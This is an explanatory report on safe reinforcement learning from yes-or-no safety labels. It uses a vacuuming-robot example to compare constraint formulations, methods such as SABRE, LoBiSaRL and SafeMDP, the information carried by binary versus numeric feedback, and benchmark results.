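# Safe reinforcement learning with yes-or-no safety feedback

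## What is safe reinforcement learning, and which four assumptions does it usually make?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. Engineers have used it for games, robot control, data-centre cooling and the fine-tuning of language models. Trial and error is a problem when errors can break things or hurt people. Safe reinforcement learning aims to keep the harm from the agent's behaviour within limits, ideally during learning as well.

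Much of the work that guarantees safety assumes that the agent receives a number after each action measuring how safe that action was. People seldom give feedback like that. They say "safe" or "unsafe", which carries less information than a number, so a method that learns from these labels needs other kinds of assumptions to compensate for the missing information.

### A robot that learns to vacuum

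*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a robot that must learn to vacuum a house. The robot should clean as much floor as it can in a given time without rolling off the staircase, driving over electrical cords or sucking up the owner's belongings.

At each step the robot is in some *state*, which here means what its sensors detect around it. It takes an *action*, such as rolling forward, turning or staying put. The *reward* is a number for that step, such as the area of floor it has just cleaned. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state after an action. They are deterministic if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and random if, for example, the wheels sometimes slip on a rug. One cleaning run is an *episode*, and its number of steps is the *horizon*, T. A *policy* is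 a rule that picks an action in each state. Learning means searching for a policy with a high expected total reward, E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t and the sum runs over the episode.

States, actions, dynamics and reward make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

Nothing so far keeps the robot off the stairs. Its designer could subtract points for every fall, but would then have to decide how many square metres of clean carpet make up for one fall. A constrained MDP avoids this decision by adding a cost for unsafe behaviour and a limit on that cost. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that respect the limit. For the robot, the cost c(s, a) is 1 when action a is unsafe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The *safety function* g(s,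 a) reverses these values, so it is 1 when the action is safe and 0 when it is unsafe. The robot does not know this function at the start, because nobody can easily write a formula that identifies cords and belongings from sensor readings.

### Four kinds of safety requirement

"Respecting the limit" can mean several things. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, go through seven common formulations. Two of those matter most here, total cost on average and total cost with certainty, along with two requirements on the safety of single actions as Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, write them. (Many papers also discount later costs; the formulas below do not.)

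| Requirement | Formula | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d | On average over many runs, at most d unsafe actions per run |
| Total cost almost surely | Pr{Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d} = 1 | With probability 1, no more than d unsafe actions in a run |
| Instantaneous | Pr{g(sₜ, aₜ) = 1} ≥ 1 − δ | The action it takes now is safe, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Long-term | Pr{g(sₖ, aₖ) = 1 for every k from t to T} ≥ 1 − δ | Every action from now to the end of the run is safe, with joint probability at least 1 − δ |

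Here d is the budget, and δ is a small tolerated probability of failure, such as 0.05. Some papers use "long-term" for limits on total cost, but this report uses it only for the joint requirement in the last row.

Expected total cost is among the most popular of these, largely because it is convenient. It has the same mathematical form as expected total reward, so a designer can combine the two into one quantity, reward minus λ times cost, and use an ordinary learning algorithm to maximize it. The weight λ increases while the agent's expected cost is above the limit and decreases while it is below. Many well-known algorithms use some version of this approach, called the Lagrangian method.

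A budget on expected total cost averages over runs, so a policy can meet it and still break the instantaneous requirement. Suppose the budget is d = 0.1 unsafe actions per run, and the robot's policy takes no unsafe actions in nineteen runs out of twenty. In the twentieth, someone has left the door to the landing open, and the robot rolls forward off the top step. Its expected total cost is 1/20, or 0.05, which is half the budget. But "forward" has no chance of being safe at the top step, so the policy breaks the instantaneous requirement there for any δ below 1. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) makes the general point that a policy can stay within an expected budget and still take isolated unsafe actions. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) notes that under a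 limit that applies at each step, low cost at one step cannot offset an excess at another.

If the total cost must almost surely stay within budget, low-cost runs can no longer make up for runs that exceed it, but safe steps can still make up for unsafe ones within a run. With d = 1, the robot may drive over one cord every evening. The survey by Wachi and colleagues shows how to turn this requirement into a step-by-step one. The robot tracks the remaining budget, and no action's cost may exceed it. Since costs are never negative, the total stays within budget exactly when every step meets this condition.

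Tomashevskiy builds a filter on a similar idea. The filter divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left to get a per-step limit, tightens that limit in dense traffic, and replaces any action whose cost exceeds it with a fallback. Across four simulated driving tasks, adding the filter to a learned policy cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. Its guarantee requires a fallback action with low enough cost in every state that comes up, which is close to one of the four assumptions discussed below.

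The instantaneous requirement is also incomplete, because it concerns only the present action. Rolling onto a polished floor that slopes towards the stairs is harmless in itself, but the robot then slides whatever it does, so no safe action remains. Small risks also add up. If each of 50 actions is independently safe with probability 0.99, the chance that all 50 are safe is only about 0.6. The long-term requirement covers both problems, because it bounds the probability that anything goes wrong between now and the end of the episode.

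A small enough limit on expected cost can also make unsafe runs rare. The probability of at least one unsafe action in a run is at most the expected number of unsafe actions, so a budget of d = δ ensures that a run has no unsafe actions with probability at least 1 − δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost built on this principle and notes that the converse is false, since a policy can meet the probability requirement and still exceed the budget. For example, a robot that drives over cords twenty times in one run out of a hundred, and never in the others, averages 0.2 unsafe actions per run, which exceeds a budget of 0.1 even though 99% of its runs have no unsafe actions.

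The robot on the landing met a budget of 0.1, and from the start of a run it has a 95% chance of finishing without an unsafe action. But Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto apply the long-term requirement at every step, from the agent's current state, so the robot fails it at the top of the stairs, where that chance has dropped to zero.

Surveys disagree on whether step-by-step requirements are harder to work with than limits on total cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls step-by-step requirements significantly harder, because the agent must stay safe at every step whatever the random outcomes. Wachi, Shen and Sui call them easier, in theory and in practice. I think both can be right, because they judge different things.

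A requirement on every action rules out more policies than a limit on total cost, so it tends to reduce reward, but it is simpler to check. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) explains that total cost is difficult to estimate accurately because it depends on the whole path a policy produces, whereas a step-by-step limit concerns one state and one action.

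### The four assumptions

The 2024 paper by Wachi and colleagues introduces an algorithm, LoBiSaRL (short for Long-term Binary-feedback Safe RL), and motivates it with a list of four things that most earlier work assumes or accepts. For the vacuuming robot they come to this:

1. **Numeric safety feedback.** After each move the robot gets a reading such as its distance from the edge of the stairs, where an owner would only say "safe" or "unsafe".
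2. **No guarantee of safety during learning.** The robot may fall down the stairs while it practises, as long as the finished policy keeps it off them.
3. **Known, deterministic dynamics.** The robot knows in advance exactly where every move will take it, and its wheels never slip.
4. **A known safe policy.** Wherever the robot finds itself, it already knows one action that is certain to be safe, such as staying put.

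Numeric feedback, known dynamics and a known safe policy are premises that must be true before a method's guarantee applies. The lack of safety during learning is instead a gap in what the method guarantees.

That gap is also separate from the choice among the four safety requirements. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that many algorithms for constrained MDPs are safe only once they have converged. Their own algorithm keeps the usual limit on expected total cost but enforces it in every episode, starting with the first. In practice, though, guarantees during training are more common for some requirements than for others. Among the methods for expected total cost that learn by interacting with their environment, the survey by Wachi, Shen and Sui lists only one, DOPE, as having a guarantee during training. Of the eight methods it lists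 for a fixed limit that must hold at every step with probability 1, seven have such a guarantee.

The LoBiSaRL paper joins the four assumptions with "and/or", meaning that a method may make only some of them. Few methods make all four, because deep-learning methods that perform well in complex environments can often work without known dynamics or a known safe policy. However, these methods usually don't guarantee safety during learning, and theoretical methods that guarantee it rely on strong assumptions.

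### What five methods take for granted

Five methods show how these assumptions vary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) presents SNO-MDP, which first maps out a safe region and then collects reward inside it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) presents SLUCB-QVI, an algorithm for random dynamics. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021) presents SPO-LF, which predicts safety from sensor features using a generalized linear model (GLM), which passes a weighted sum of features through a fixed curve. The other two methods are SABRE (Bennett, Misra and Kallus), which collects labels between episodes, and LoBiSaRL. Under its own assumptions, each method guarantees that the agent stays safe during learning.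 SABRE's guarantee holds with certainty, because the algorithm only follows policies already known to be safe; the other four guarantees hold with high probability.

| Method | Safety feedback | Dynamics | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, Wachi and Sui | Noisy number | Known, deterministic | A starting set of safe states; limits on how sharply safety varies between states |
| SLUCB-QVI, Amani and colleagues | Noisy number | Unknown, random, linear in known features | A safe action in every state, with its safety value; safety linear in the same features |
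| SPO-LF, Wachi and colleagues | Noisy reading of a value between 0 and 1 | Known, deterministic | A starting set of safe states; usually a few safety samples; safety follows a GLM |
| SABRE, Bennett and colleagues | Noise-free label | Unknown, random | A policy that is safe in every state; a class of finite VC dimension that contains the safety function |
| LoBiSaRL, Wachi and colleagues | Label, possibly noisy | Unknown, random | A conservative policy, which changes the state only a little at each step; safety follows a GLM with smoothly varying features |

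None of the five methods relies on more than two of the four assumptions. SNO-MDP needs numerical safety feedback and known dynamics, and SLUCB-QVI needs numerical safety feedback and a known safe policy. SPO-LF is a borderline case on the type of feedback it needs. Its theory covers noisy readings of a numerical value, but the LoBiSaRL paper counts it as able to handle yes-or-no labels, since a 0-or-1 label can be treated as a very noisy reading of the probability that a state is safe.

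The table differs in two places from the comparison in the LoBiSaRL paper. That paper lists SABRE under "GLM", but Bennett and colleagues' guarantees do not depend on a linear model of safety, which they use for an illustration and for their experiment. Their theory covers any class of candidate safety functions with a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many points the class can label in every possible way. The LoBiSaRL paper also lists no additional assumptions for SNO-MDP or SPO-LF, although both need a set of states that the agent knows to be safe before it starts.

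Every row of the last column has an entry because, as Vignola and colleagues point out, no policy can be certified as safe without prior knowledge. Wachi and Sui identify two requirements. The agent must know of some safe state or action, or it cannot safely make even its first move. Safety must also follow some pattern, or the agent cannot use what it learns in one place to judge the next. SABRE and LoBiSaRL both work with labels and random, unknown dynamics, but they meet these requirements differently. SABRE has a policy that is safe everywhere, so it can be flexible about the pattern. LoBiSaRL does without that policy and relies instead on a GLM, smooth features and a conservative policy that need not be safe everywhere.

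## How much less does a yes-or-no label tell the learner than a number?

How much a learner loses when it gets a yes-or-no label instead of a number depends on what it already knows about the pattern of safety and where it can collect labels.

### Rolling towards the stairs

Suppose the vacuuming robot starts 4 metres from the top of a staircase and rolls straight towards it without knowing where the edge is. It stops for feedback at 0, 1 and 2 metres from its starting point.

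With numeric feedback, the robot might receive its distance from the edge in metres, with readings of 4, 3 and 2. Suppose it also knows that this safety value v is a linear function of its position x. Two readings then determine the line, v(x) = 4 − x, and the third fits it. The line reaches zero at x = 4, so the robot has located the edge while still 2 metres short of it.

The robot can keep moving on the weaker assumption that the safety value changes by at most 1 per metre (a Lipschitz condition). The reading of 2 at x = 2 then guarantees that v(x) ≥ 2 − (x − 2) at any point further on. This bound stays above zero until x = 4, so the one reading certifies another 2 metres. If the value could change by up to 2 per metre, the reading would certify only 1 more metre. But the robot could roll that metre, read 1, certify another half metre, and keep moving towards the edge in this way without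 going over. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a similar algorithm, in which the agent may enter a state only once confidence bounds put its safety value above a threshold, and the set of certified states grows as the agent explores.

With labels, the robot receives only "safe" three times. The edge could be 1 centimetre past the 2-metre mark or on the far side of the house. Linearity means there is at most one edge ahead, but doesn't locate it. The limit of 1 per metre doesn't help either, because a "safe" label means only that the distance from the edge is above zero. That distance could be a millimetre, so the label doesn't show that the robot can safely move any further.

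Labels can locate an edge quickly if the learner can ask about both sides of it. Suppose the owner will answer questions about any position and says that 8 metres is unsafe. The robot asks about the midpoint between 2 and 8 metres, then repeatedly asks about the midpoint of whichever half must contain the edge. Ten answers narrow the range containing the edge from 6 metres to less than 1 centimetre. But some of those questions are about positions past the edge, and a robot that can get labels only by rolling to each position would fall the first time it tried an unsafe one.

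### The region of disagreement

Bennett and colleagues use two definitions from active learning, the study of learners that choose which examples to have labelled. Let F be the class of candidate safety functions, and let D be the labels collected so far, each recorded as a state s, an action a and a label c. The *version space* is the set of candidates that fit every label:

V(D) = {f in F : f(s, a) = c for every (s, a, c) in D}

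The *region of disagreement* for an action a is the set of states in which those candidates still give different answers:

RDₐ(D) = {s : there are f and f′ in V(D) with f(s, a) ≠ f′(s, a)}

In the stairs example, each candidate places the edge at some distance θ and classifies every position short of θ as safe. After three "safe" labels, the version space contains every candidate with θ > 2, and the region of disagreement is everything beyond 2 metres. If every candidate in the version space classifies an action as safe, then it is safe, provided that F contains the true safety function. Bennett and colleagues call the need for this assumption a major limitation of their work.

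They use a two-panel figure to show how much less the learner can infer from labels than from numbers. In both panels, there is a single action, the states lie along a line, and the learner knows that safety is linear. On the left, the learner has noise-free labels for one cluster of safe states and one of unsafe states. The shaded region of disagreement fills the gap between the clusters, because the boundary could lie anywhere in it. On the right, the learner has noisy numbers, where a positive value means safe. Despite the noise, it can fit a line through them, and at 95% confidence the region of disagreement shrinks to a narrow band around the point where the line crosses zero.

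The figure shows the most favourable case for numbers, because a straight line lets the learner extrapolate a long way. If the learner knew only a limit on how sharply safety varies, it could certify only a neighbourhood around each reading, and the band would be wider.

### A careful learner hears only "safe"

The learner in the left panel has labels from both sides of the boundary, but a learner that must never act unsafely cannot get labels from the unsafe side through its own actions. If the labels are noise-free, every label it gets by acting will be "safe".

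These labels may also give the learner no new information. Suppose the learner takes an action only when the action is safe under every candidate in the version space. It then knows the label before it acts, so the label rules out no candidates and the region of disagreement doesn't change. The robot in the example didn't follow this rule. The "safe" label at its starting point did not certify the first metre, and the robot was lucky that the first 2 metres were safe. With numeric readings, the robot can be certain that its position is safe and still learn how far away the edge is.

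Labels do generalise between points the learner already knows to be safe. Suppose the robot judges safety from two sensor features, F contains every way of dividing that plane with a straight line, and the learner has seen only "safe" labels. If three points are safe, so is every point in the triangle between them, because no straight line can put all three corners on one side and an interior point on the other. For any point outside the triangle, some line separates it from the three corners, so the learner can't conclude that the point is safe.

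The learner therefore needs another source of information. SABRE, an algorithm by Bennett and colleagues, shrinks the region of disagreement by asking an expert about actions the agent has not taken. At the top of the stairs, the robot can learn that "forward" is unsafe without rolling forward.

### What noise takes away and what it adds

So far we have assumed that each label is correct and final. In practice, the wheels may slip on one approach in a thousand, or the owner may overlook a cord, so one "safe" label does not prove that an action is safe.

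If an action has probability p of being unsafe on each independent trial, the chance of n safe trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. After n safe trials in a row, the learner can therefore have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three and use it to bound the risk of side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

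The learner needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that an action fails less than once in 1,000 trials. A robot would need a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 per action to have a 95% chance of completing 50 independent actions without a failure. The trials are also dangerous, because if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the robot would fail three times on average during 3,000 trials.

Rarer failures require far longer records. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. To demonstrate with 95% confidence a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure, which matches the 3/n bound.

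A learner can need fewer stops with numbers than with labels, because numbers show near misses. Suppose the robot brakes at the top step and stops 10 centimetres short on average, with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. Twenty measured gaps would give rough estimates of both figures. If the gaps follow a normal curve, about 1 stop in 2,000 would go over the edge. Twenty "safe" labels from the same stops rule out only failure rates above about 14%. The numeric estimate depends heavily on the normal curve, since twenty measurements give little direct evidence about events that rare.

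Noise can also be useful, because if labels become less reliable near the edge, the proportion of "safe" answers shows how near the edge is. Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, calculate how much such a yes-or-no answer tells the learner. In the simplest version of their problem, the learner sees only whether each noisy measurement falls below a fixed threshold, and estimates the average measurement from how often that happens. For the robot, this would mean standing still while a noisy sensor reports "safe" whenever its distance reading is above zero.

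For normally distributed noise and many measurements, their formula gives these exchange rates:

| Distance from the edge, in standard deviations of the noise | Labels worth one numeric reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 69 |
| 4 | about 1,800 |

At the edge, a label gives more than half as much information as a numerical reading. With half a metre of noise, a robot 2 metres away is four standard deviations from the edge, and only about 1 label in 30,000 would be "unsafe". Nearly all the information is in those rare labels, so the robot has to wait a long time for it. Without noise, it would never get an "unsafe" label at that distance.

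Some results on one-bit learning are much more encouraging. Lau and Scarlett's *Sequential 1-bit Mean Estimation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2025) presents an estimator that needs almost as few samples as one that sees full measurements. *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* (2026) finds that a learner looking for the best of several options needs more samples only by a logarithmic factor. Kipnis and Duchi need only 1.6 bits to match each full measurement, wherever the average lies, because they move the threshold towards it. But these methods can choose how to turn a measurement into a bit, while a safety label always compares the robot's position with the edge of the stairs. The robot can therefore get more informative labels only by going closer to the stairs.

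Noisy labels can still support safe learning if the learner can collect many of them for each thing it tries. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study an agent that receives only one-bit human judgments. Several people judge whether each episode was harmless, and the algorithm estimates the safety margin from the share of "yes" answers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of episodes it needs to come within ε of the best reward grows as ε⁻⁶, the same leading rate as an earlier method with numeric signals. Each episode needs on the order of ε⁻² judges, so the number of human judgments grows as ε⁻⁸. Halving the error would therefore take about 64 times as many episodes and 256 times as many judgments.

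In this setting, learning from labels instead of numbers mostly requires extra judgments, with few extra episodes. This result assumes that the learner starts with a known safe policy and knows the curve that links the margin to the chance of a "yes". Logistic models, covered in a later section, use such a curve. If every judge were perfectly accurate, they would all say "yes" to every episode within the limit, and the algorithm could not distinguish a wide margin from a narrow one.

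### An experiment in which numbers did not help

The best evidence that labels can be as good as numbers comes from *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026). The paper studies offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded behaviour without acting in the environment. Its method keeps the recorded episodes that look safe and trains a policy to imitate them.

One experiment compared two versions of the same filter, trained on the same 200 episodes. One version received a single bit per episode, indicating whether the episode's total cost exceeded the budget. The other received the total cost as a number. The network design, the share of episodes to keep and the imitation step were identical. Both versions were tested on 15 simulated tasks, five with a speed limit for walking or swimming robots and ten in which a robot must navigate around hazards. Results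 were averaged over three random seeds.

The table gives the share of kept episodes that were actually over budget and the resulting policy's average cost per episode. Bold marks a cost within budget.

| Task | Budget | Unsafe share kept, bit | Unsafe share kept, number | Policy cost, bit | Policy cost, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 0.190 | 0.238 | **6.6** | 31.0 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 0.123 | 0.119 | **0.5** | **0.0** |
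| Ant | 20 | 0.358 | 0.348 | **1.3** | **1.9** |
| Hopper | 20 | 0.360 | 0.398 | 49.5 | **7.4** |
| Swimmer | 20 | 0.150 | 0.224 | 21.0 | **19.6** |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 0.288 | 0.281 | **7.3** | **7.5** |
| CarGoal2 | 25 | 0.325 | 0.341 | **18.7** | **18.7** |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 0.195 | 0.197 | **10.9** | **9.9** |
| PointGoal2 | 25 | 0.358 | 0.356 | **18.8** | **17.6** |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 0.360 | 0.375 | **16.0** | **19.0** |
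| PointButton2 | 25 | 0.430 | 0.463 | 27.1 | 30.1 |
| CarButton1 | 25 | 0.422 | 0.461 | **16.9** | **20.6** |
| CarButton2 | 25 | 0.409 | 0.414 | **19.3** | **22.8** |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 0.137 | 0.162 | **1.2** | **2.8** |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 0.208 | 0.299 | 64.5 | 48.7 |

The numeric version kept a larger share of unsafe episodes on 11 of the 15 tasks, and its share was 0.024 higher on average across all 15. Its policies met the budget on 12 tasks, compared with 11 for the yes-or-no version. Only the yes-or-no version met the budget on HalfCheetah, and only the numeric version met it on Hopper and Swimmer. On Swimmer, the two versions' costs were just either side of the limit, and on Hopper the cost varied widely between seeds. Haroon and Fleming treat the difference of one task as noise. This seems right, since the yes-or-no version's count moved between 11 and 13 when they changed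 the number of labelled episodes.

Haroon and Fleming conclude that the extra information did not help because safety in these tasks depends on a few features of the state that are easy to tell apart. When safe and unsafe episodes look that different, one bit is enough to separate them. The number of states explains little, even though a label on a thousand-step episode can be treated as a weak label on each of its states, which turns 200 bits into 200,000 examples. When they showed the filter only a hundredth of the states, the unsafe share rose from 0.29 to 0.35, and 10 tasks still came out within budget.

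A graded signal did seem to help elsewhere in the same paper. On nine of the 11 tasks where both methods met the limit, a filter trained on comparisons between short clips, which ranks episodes from safer to less safe, led to lower average costs than cloning every episode under budget. Haroon and Fleming attribute this to filtering by label, which keeps every episode up to the budget, so the policy learns to imitate borderline ones too.

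The main comparison does not settle the question for a robot that must stay off the stairs while it learns. Across the pools, 9% to 52% of episodes were safe, so a random sample of 200 from one pool would contain roughly 100 to 180 unsafe ones. The filter could learn from unsafe actions that other policies had already taken in simulation. Its labels therefore came from both sides of the boundary between safe and unsafe, as in the left panel of Bennett and colleagues' figure.

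The safety standard was also much looser. A policy passed if its average cost per episode was within budget, and the filters could meet that standard while keeping many unsafe episodes. Even when Haroon and Fleming cloned only episodes that were truly within budget, about a quarter of the resulting policies' episodes went over budget.

If a learner has only ever acted safely, all 200 yes-or-no labels would be the same. A filter trained on them could label every episode safe and make no errors on its training data. The 200 numerical costs would still differ, so a filter trained on them could learn to distinguish an episode with a cost of 2 from one with a cost of 24.

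## Which methods need a number, and why do they?

The LoBiSaRL paper lists numeric safety feedback among the things that most earlier work assumes or accepts, but yes-or-no labels work just as well for methods that only average the feedback over many episodes. They usually don't work for methods that use the feedback to judge a state the agent has not yet entered.

### Averaging costs over episodes

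The Lagrangian method maximises reward minus λ times cost, and it adjusts λ to keep the average cost near its limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0, of f(θ) − λ g(θ)

where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy. For a budget on total cost, f(θ) is the expected total reward and g(θ) is the expected total cost minus the budget d. An algorithm can work towards a solution by repeating three steps:

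1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Change θ so that the policy more often takes actions that led to a high total of reward minus λ times cost.
3. Add a multiple of (average cost − d) to λ, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.

Suppose the vacuuming robot has a budget of 0.1 unsafe actions per run, and λ is 2, so that one unsafe action cancels out 2 square metres of cleaned floor. In a batch of 20 runs, the robot takes 6 unsafe actions, or 0.3 per run. If the third step multiplies the difference from the budget by 5, λ rises by 5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 1, to 3, and the next policy update penalises unsafe actions more heavily. If the following batch has only one unsafe action, the average is 0.05 and λ falls to 2.75.

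The second step uses a slope, but not the slope of the cost function. For a policy that picks actions at random with adjustable probabilities, the standard formula for the direction in which to change θ is

E[Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Σₖ₌ₜ… (rₖ − λcₖ)]

where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and the inner sum runs from step t to the end of the episode. The slope ∇ applies to the policy's probabilities, which the designer's own program computes. The costs are only added up, so it makes no difference whether they jump from 0 to 1 or vary smoothly.

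The algorithm can therefore use a cost of 0 or 1 without any change. The expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe actions per episode, and dividing it by the number of steps gives the violation rate. Averaging many of these one-bit labels gives the number that the algorithm needs.

The same is true of constrained policy optimization, or CPO, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. CPO calculates a new penalty weight at every update instead of slowly adjusting λ. It estimates how a small change in the policy would affect the expected reward and the expected cost. Among the changes it predicts will stay within the limit, it then picks the one with the highest predicted reward. It calculates both estimates by averaging over episodes.

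These methods do not firmly guarantee safety during learning. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) says that CPO is guaranteed to nearly satisfy the constraints at each update, but that its approximations sometimes lead to bad updates. In the paper's tests on 20 navigation tasks, CPO's final policy was within the cost limit on 8, compared with 14 for a Lagrangian version of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

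Ray and colleagues had already found a similar pattern on 18 tasks. They compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, a related algorithm. The table gives their results relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores safety and scores 1 on every measure.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
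| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods finished close to the limit, but over all of training they still had about a quarter as many unsafe interactions per step as PPO. The budget allowed some of these unsafe interactions. Wachi and colleagues (2023) looked at individual episodes on two of the tasks and found that CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian repeatedly exceeded the limit, especially early in training.

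### What the benchmarks supply

Ray and colleagues ran their comparison on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that they built for this purpose. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) calls it one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, and Vignola and colleagues still used it in 2026. Ji and colleagues built its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. If most methods needed numeric feedback, one would expect these benchmarks to provide it. Mostly they provide labels:

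| Benchmark and hazard | Cost at each step |
|---|---|
| Safety Gym, all 18 constrained tasks | 1 for any unsafe interaction, otherwise 0 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, speed limits | 1 above the limit, otherwise 0 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, robot hands | 1 if a restricted finger joint leaves its allowed range, otherwise 0 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, pillars and wrong buttons | A fixed amount on contact |
| Safety-Gymnasium, hazardous areas | An amount that grows towards the centre of the area |

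Safety Gym's use of yes-or-no costs was a deliberate choice. Its source file, *engine.py*, can base the cost of knocking a vase on the vase's speed, but a default setting turns every cost into 1 or 0. Speed limits in its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, work similarly. The simulator computes the robot's exact speed, but according to the *Safe Velocity* page, the cost is 1 if that speed is above a threshold and 0 if not. The threshold is half the top speed the robot reached when trained without a limit.

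The exception in the last row would not help a careful learner much. According to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, the cost of a hazardous area is zero until the agent enters it, and then increases with depth. An agent outside the area therefore gets the same zero whether it is a centimetre or 5 metres away. A number can help the agent avoid its first mistake only if it varies on the safe side of the boundary.

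Agents in these benchmarks do get other numbers. In the successor's navigation tasks, for example, Safety-Gymnasium's simulated lidar shows how near the hazards are in 16 directions. These readings are part of the state, not the safety feedback, so the agent must still learn which readings go with a cost. But they make the pattern much easier to learn, which may help explain why one bit per episode was enough in Haroon and Fleming's experiments on similar tasks.

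Labels are common elsewhere too. The *Cost Function* page of MASA, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, defines a cost as a function of the labels attached to a state. In all these cases, a program supplies the cost after every step without human effort. *TraCeS* (Low and Kumar, 2025) points out that outside a simulator, designers often don't know the cost function or find it hard to specify, and tries to learn it from sparse labels instead.

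### Growing a safe region from readings

A method that allows no unsafe actions during learning has to judge whether a state is safe before the agent enters it. In their 2021 paper on SPO-LF, Wachi and colleagues describe Gaussian processes as a mainstream way to do this. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which similar states tend to have similar values. Given noisy readings at some states, it estimates the value at every state, with a standard deviation that grows with distance from the readings.

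Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, use one in an algorithm called SafeMDP. Every state s has an unknown safety value v(s), and it is safe if v(s) is at least a threshold h. The dynamics are known and deterministic. The agent starts in a small set of states that it knows to be safe, and the algorithm enlarges this set as follows:

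1. The agent takes a noisy reading of the safety value in its current state.
2. The Gaussian process uses all the readings so far to compute an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every state, including those the agent has never visited.
3. These give a confidence interval, μ(s) ± √β · σ(s), where β sets how cautious the agent is. The algorithm intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the intervals never widen. Call the lower end l(s).
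4. A new state s counts as safe if some state s′ already in the set satisfies l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h. Here d is the distance between the two states and L is the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance.
5. Among the states whose readings could enlarge the set, the agent goes to the one with the widest interval, provided it can get there and back safely.

For the robot 2 metres from the stairs, with L = 1 and a threshold of zero, a few noisy readings might give an interval from 1.8 to 2.2 metres. The lower end then certifies the next 1.8 metres as safe.

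Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters a state below the threshold. With the same probability, it also finds every state it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of readings.

**The fourth step fails if the robot receives only labels.** From a noise-free "safe" label, the robot learns only that the safety value is at least h, so the interval runs from h to infinity. The condition becomes h − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h, which holds only when the distance is zero, so the set doesn't grow. SafeMDP gives its starting states this same interval because they are known only to be safe, and the set can start to grow only when numeric readings raise a lower end above h.

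Converting the labels to readings of 1 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe", with a threshold of ½, doesn't work. On a floor divided into squares, the value drops from 1 to 0 between neighbouring squares at the edge of the stairs, so L must be at least 1 per square. With that L, even a certain reading of 1 allows a 0 on the next square, so the robot can't move. With a smaller L it could move, but the assumption would be false at the edge, and the robot would fall there.

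SNO-MDP, by Wachi and Sui, certifies its safe region with the same kind of inference, so it could not complete that step with only a yes-or-no label. The linear method of Amani and colleagues also extrapolates from numbers, but it uses a linear model instead of a Gaussian process.

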